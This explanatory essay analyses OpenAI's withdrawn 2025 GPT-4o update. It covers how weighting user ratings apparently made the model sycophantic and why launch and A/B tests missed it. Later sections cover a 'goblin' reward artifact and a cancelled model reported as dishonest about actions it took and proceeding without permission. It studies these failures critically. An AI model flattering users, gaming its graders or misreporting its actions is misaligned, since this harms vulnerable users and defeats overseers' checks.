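The standard account of preference training has one reward model, but OpenAI trained GPT-4o on several reward signals at once. They covered questions such as whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the company's published rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users liked it. OpenAI gave each signal a weight. In the simplest form, the combined reward would be

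r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

where each r is one signal and each w its weight. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this data often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. It believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

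OpenAI hasn't published the signals' weights or explained what the primary signal consists of, so these numbers are made up. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer one point below an honest one, while the user-feedback signal scores it two points above. Suppose also that the two weights add up to 1, τ is 0.1, and the starting model flatters in 10% of its answers.

| Weight of user feedback | Flattery's lead in the combined reward | Flattering answers at the theoretical optimum |
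|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2% |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | 4% |
| 0.4 | +0.2 | 45% |

If two changes each moved a tenth of the weight to user feedback, testers would see flattery in 4% of answers with either change alone, which is still less than in the starting model. With both changes, they would see it in 45%. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI, where staff tested many adjustments separately before combining them. The company says each had looked beneficial individually.

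But the cause is much less certain than the timeline. OpenAI called its diagnosis an "early assessment" and listed user feedback, memory and fresher data among the changes that may have contributed. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but the company had no evidence that it did so generally. OpenAI did not publish an ablation, which could have separated these causes by retraining the model with one change left out at a time.

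OpenAI's two accounts also differ slightly. In the shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blames too much focus on short-term feedback and describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals as a normal part of how it teaches its models. In the later one, it calls the signal based on these ratings an addition. The update may therefore have expanded the role of user ratings instead of introducing them. Later reporting was more definite about the cause. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, OpenAI's teams concluded that they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. This supports the company's explanation, but it comes from the same internal investigation, not an independent test.

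### Why the checks didn't stop it

Most results from OpenAI's pre-launch checks were good. The tests on fixed sets of prompts, including those for behaviour, generally looked fine. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress. No launch test measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it and the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

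The last step was an A/B test, in which the company gives a small number of users the new model and compares their reactions with those of other users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that one candidate, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily.

Some of the experts who tried the model before launch told colleagues that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though some were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that members of the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users and keep conversations going, and set up a channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI launched it anyway because the user results were good, and later called this "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison thought the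 company's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the experts.

A/B tests like this one can't provide an independent check on a model trained on user ratings, because OpenAI includes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in these tests. If users tend to overrate flattery, training rewards it, and the higher ratings then count as an improvement in the launch test. Such a test can still detect when a reward model has misjudged what users like, but not users' own mistakes about which answers are good for them. Cheng and colleagues' experiments with supportive and critical AIs suggest that users do make such mistakes.

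### What the case says about the two views

This case strongly supports the relocation view. A major developer released a model that had apparently learned to please its judges even when that made its advice worse, and a higher approval rate helped it pass its final check. The model didn't need access to files or a scoring program to do this. But we can't tell how much of the flattery exploited users' mistakes and how much gave them what they really wanted. The testers liked HH, but ChatGPT's most vocal users quickly complained about it after the release. The two groups may have had different tastes. Or flattery may be pleasant in a single answer but irritating in every conversation, which would fit OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback.

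There is also good support for the suppression view. If OpenAI's diagnosis is right, a better reward signal had limited sycophancy until the company weakened that signal, so training on human judgments doesn't inevitably produce sycophancy. Ordinary users could also see the fault, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within four days of starting the rollout. Nobody reported that the model had tampered with anything.

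However, the reversal was only partial. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known as GG, which was one of the updates that chief executive Sam Altman described as too sycophantic. The company kept GG because it didn't want to lose that version's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. In March, Altman and other leaders had already received a wave of strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. Users and staff caught the most blatantly sycophantic version, but a milder one remained the default for hundreds of millions of people.

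The consequences for some users may have been serious. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. These cases aren't limited to the few days of the withdrawn update, and they don't establish that sycophancy caused the crises. There is no evidence that GPT-4o had learned to pick out vulnerable people, as the model did in Williams and colleagues' simulation. But a model that validates everybody could do the most harm to people with delusions without identifying them. Either way, average user ratings would hide the problem. After August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, far too few to noticeably change the result of an A/B test.

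The case is weaker evidence about the chat models of 2022 to 2024. Many of those models learned mainly from paid annotators, who could be instructed to penalize flattery, whereas the April update gave users more influence. The case also doesn't show that annotators had been restraining flattery, because OpenAI hasn't said whether its primary signal came from annotators, written rules or automatic graders.

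### Changes to launch tests and training

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results were good. It also planned to give more weight to experts' hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before its release.

OpenAI had also said in its first account that it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This could reduce the reward for flattery if people come to regret acting on it. In Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, judging advice after its results were known made the chatbot more honest. But people may also stay satisfied for months because they have become attached to a chatbot, and rewarding later effects gives a model more opportunity to influence how users will feel. The remedy's success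 therefore depends on whether OpenAI measures how well the advice worked or only whether people came back.

Fortune (2025) quoted outside experts who thought targeted fixes might bring small improvements, but fully solving the problem would require larger changes to how companies develop and train models. OpenAI changed the training for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company scored each answer for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal.

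| Model | Sycophancy score on fixed prompts (lower is better) | Change in sycophancy in early use, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, most recent version | 0.145 | – |
| GPT-5, main chat model | 0.052 | −69% for free users, −75% for paid users |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 | – |

These figures compare GPT-5 with the GPT-4o of August 2025, not with the withdrawn update, for which OpenAI gives no score. Because OpenAI had also trained the models on a sycophancy score, they may have learned partly to avoid the sycophancy its grader could detect. The results from real conversations are more convincing than those on fixed prompts because users chose the topics. These results fit the suppression view's claim that a developer can substantially reduce sycophancy by changing the reward.

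OpenAI still used user preferences in training. GPT-5 included a router that chose which model answered, and OpenAI continuously trained it on signals that included how often users preferred a response. Commercial pressure also continued. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" because the safer model wasn't connecting with users. One goal was to increase daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

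That same month, OpenAI updated the default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports a 65–80% reduction in responses that fell short of what the company wanted in sensitive conversations. The company also added tests, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, but many people protested. The company then restored it for paying subscribers, some of whom had become attached to its people-pleasing style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that these users preferred the model's "conversational style and warmth" and said their feedback had directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o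 each day when OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives the date as 13 February 2026 and says that other companies' software could still use the model.

These users knew GPT-4o well and had an alternative, so their choice looks more like a lasting preference than a mistake made in a quick rating. But they may have valued its warmth despite its sycophancy. GPT-4o was no longer the default and most people had to pay to use it, so the 0.1% figure doesn't show that hardly anyone liked it.

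### Related faults in 2026

OpenAI investigated another reward-driven habit much more thoroughly. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI later traced the habit to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so it used the word nearly 80 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

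The researchers compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they examined. As mentions of goblins became more common under the Nerdy instructions during training, they also increased by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. Answers written by the models then became training examples for later models, which reinforced the habit.

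OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it used the creature words more often than GPT-5.4 although it never had a Nerdy setting. The fault was mostly harmless in ordinary use, but it supports the relocation view's claim that optimization finds small errors in a reward. It also shows that the resulting habits can spread to situations where nobody rewarded them. Unlike the sycophantic update, the fault probably came from a scoring error rather than users' taste, because OpenAI reports that it rewarded the creature words unknowingly and that users had complained about the models' overfamiliar tone.

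OpenAI's more recent launch decisions give mixed evidence about what it learned from April 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for the default models released that August, covers mental health and emotional reliance but lists no separate sycophancy test. In long simulated conversations involving self-harm, the share of acceptable responses fell from 96.7% for the previous model to 90.1% for the larger new one. The company released it anyway, because trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and promised to investigate the difference. As in April 2025, OpenAI gave results from real use more weight than a warning from another test, but this time it measured bad responses in those trials instead of relying on whether users liked the model.

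After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to stop launches over a model's behaviour. It did so in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken and sometimes went ahead with a task without asking for permission. The reported reasons don't link these faults to user ratings, so this isn't a clear case of a model pleasing its evaluators.
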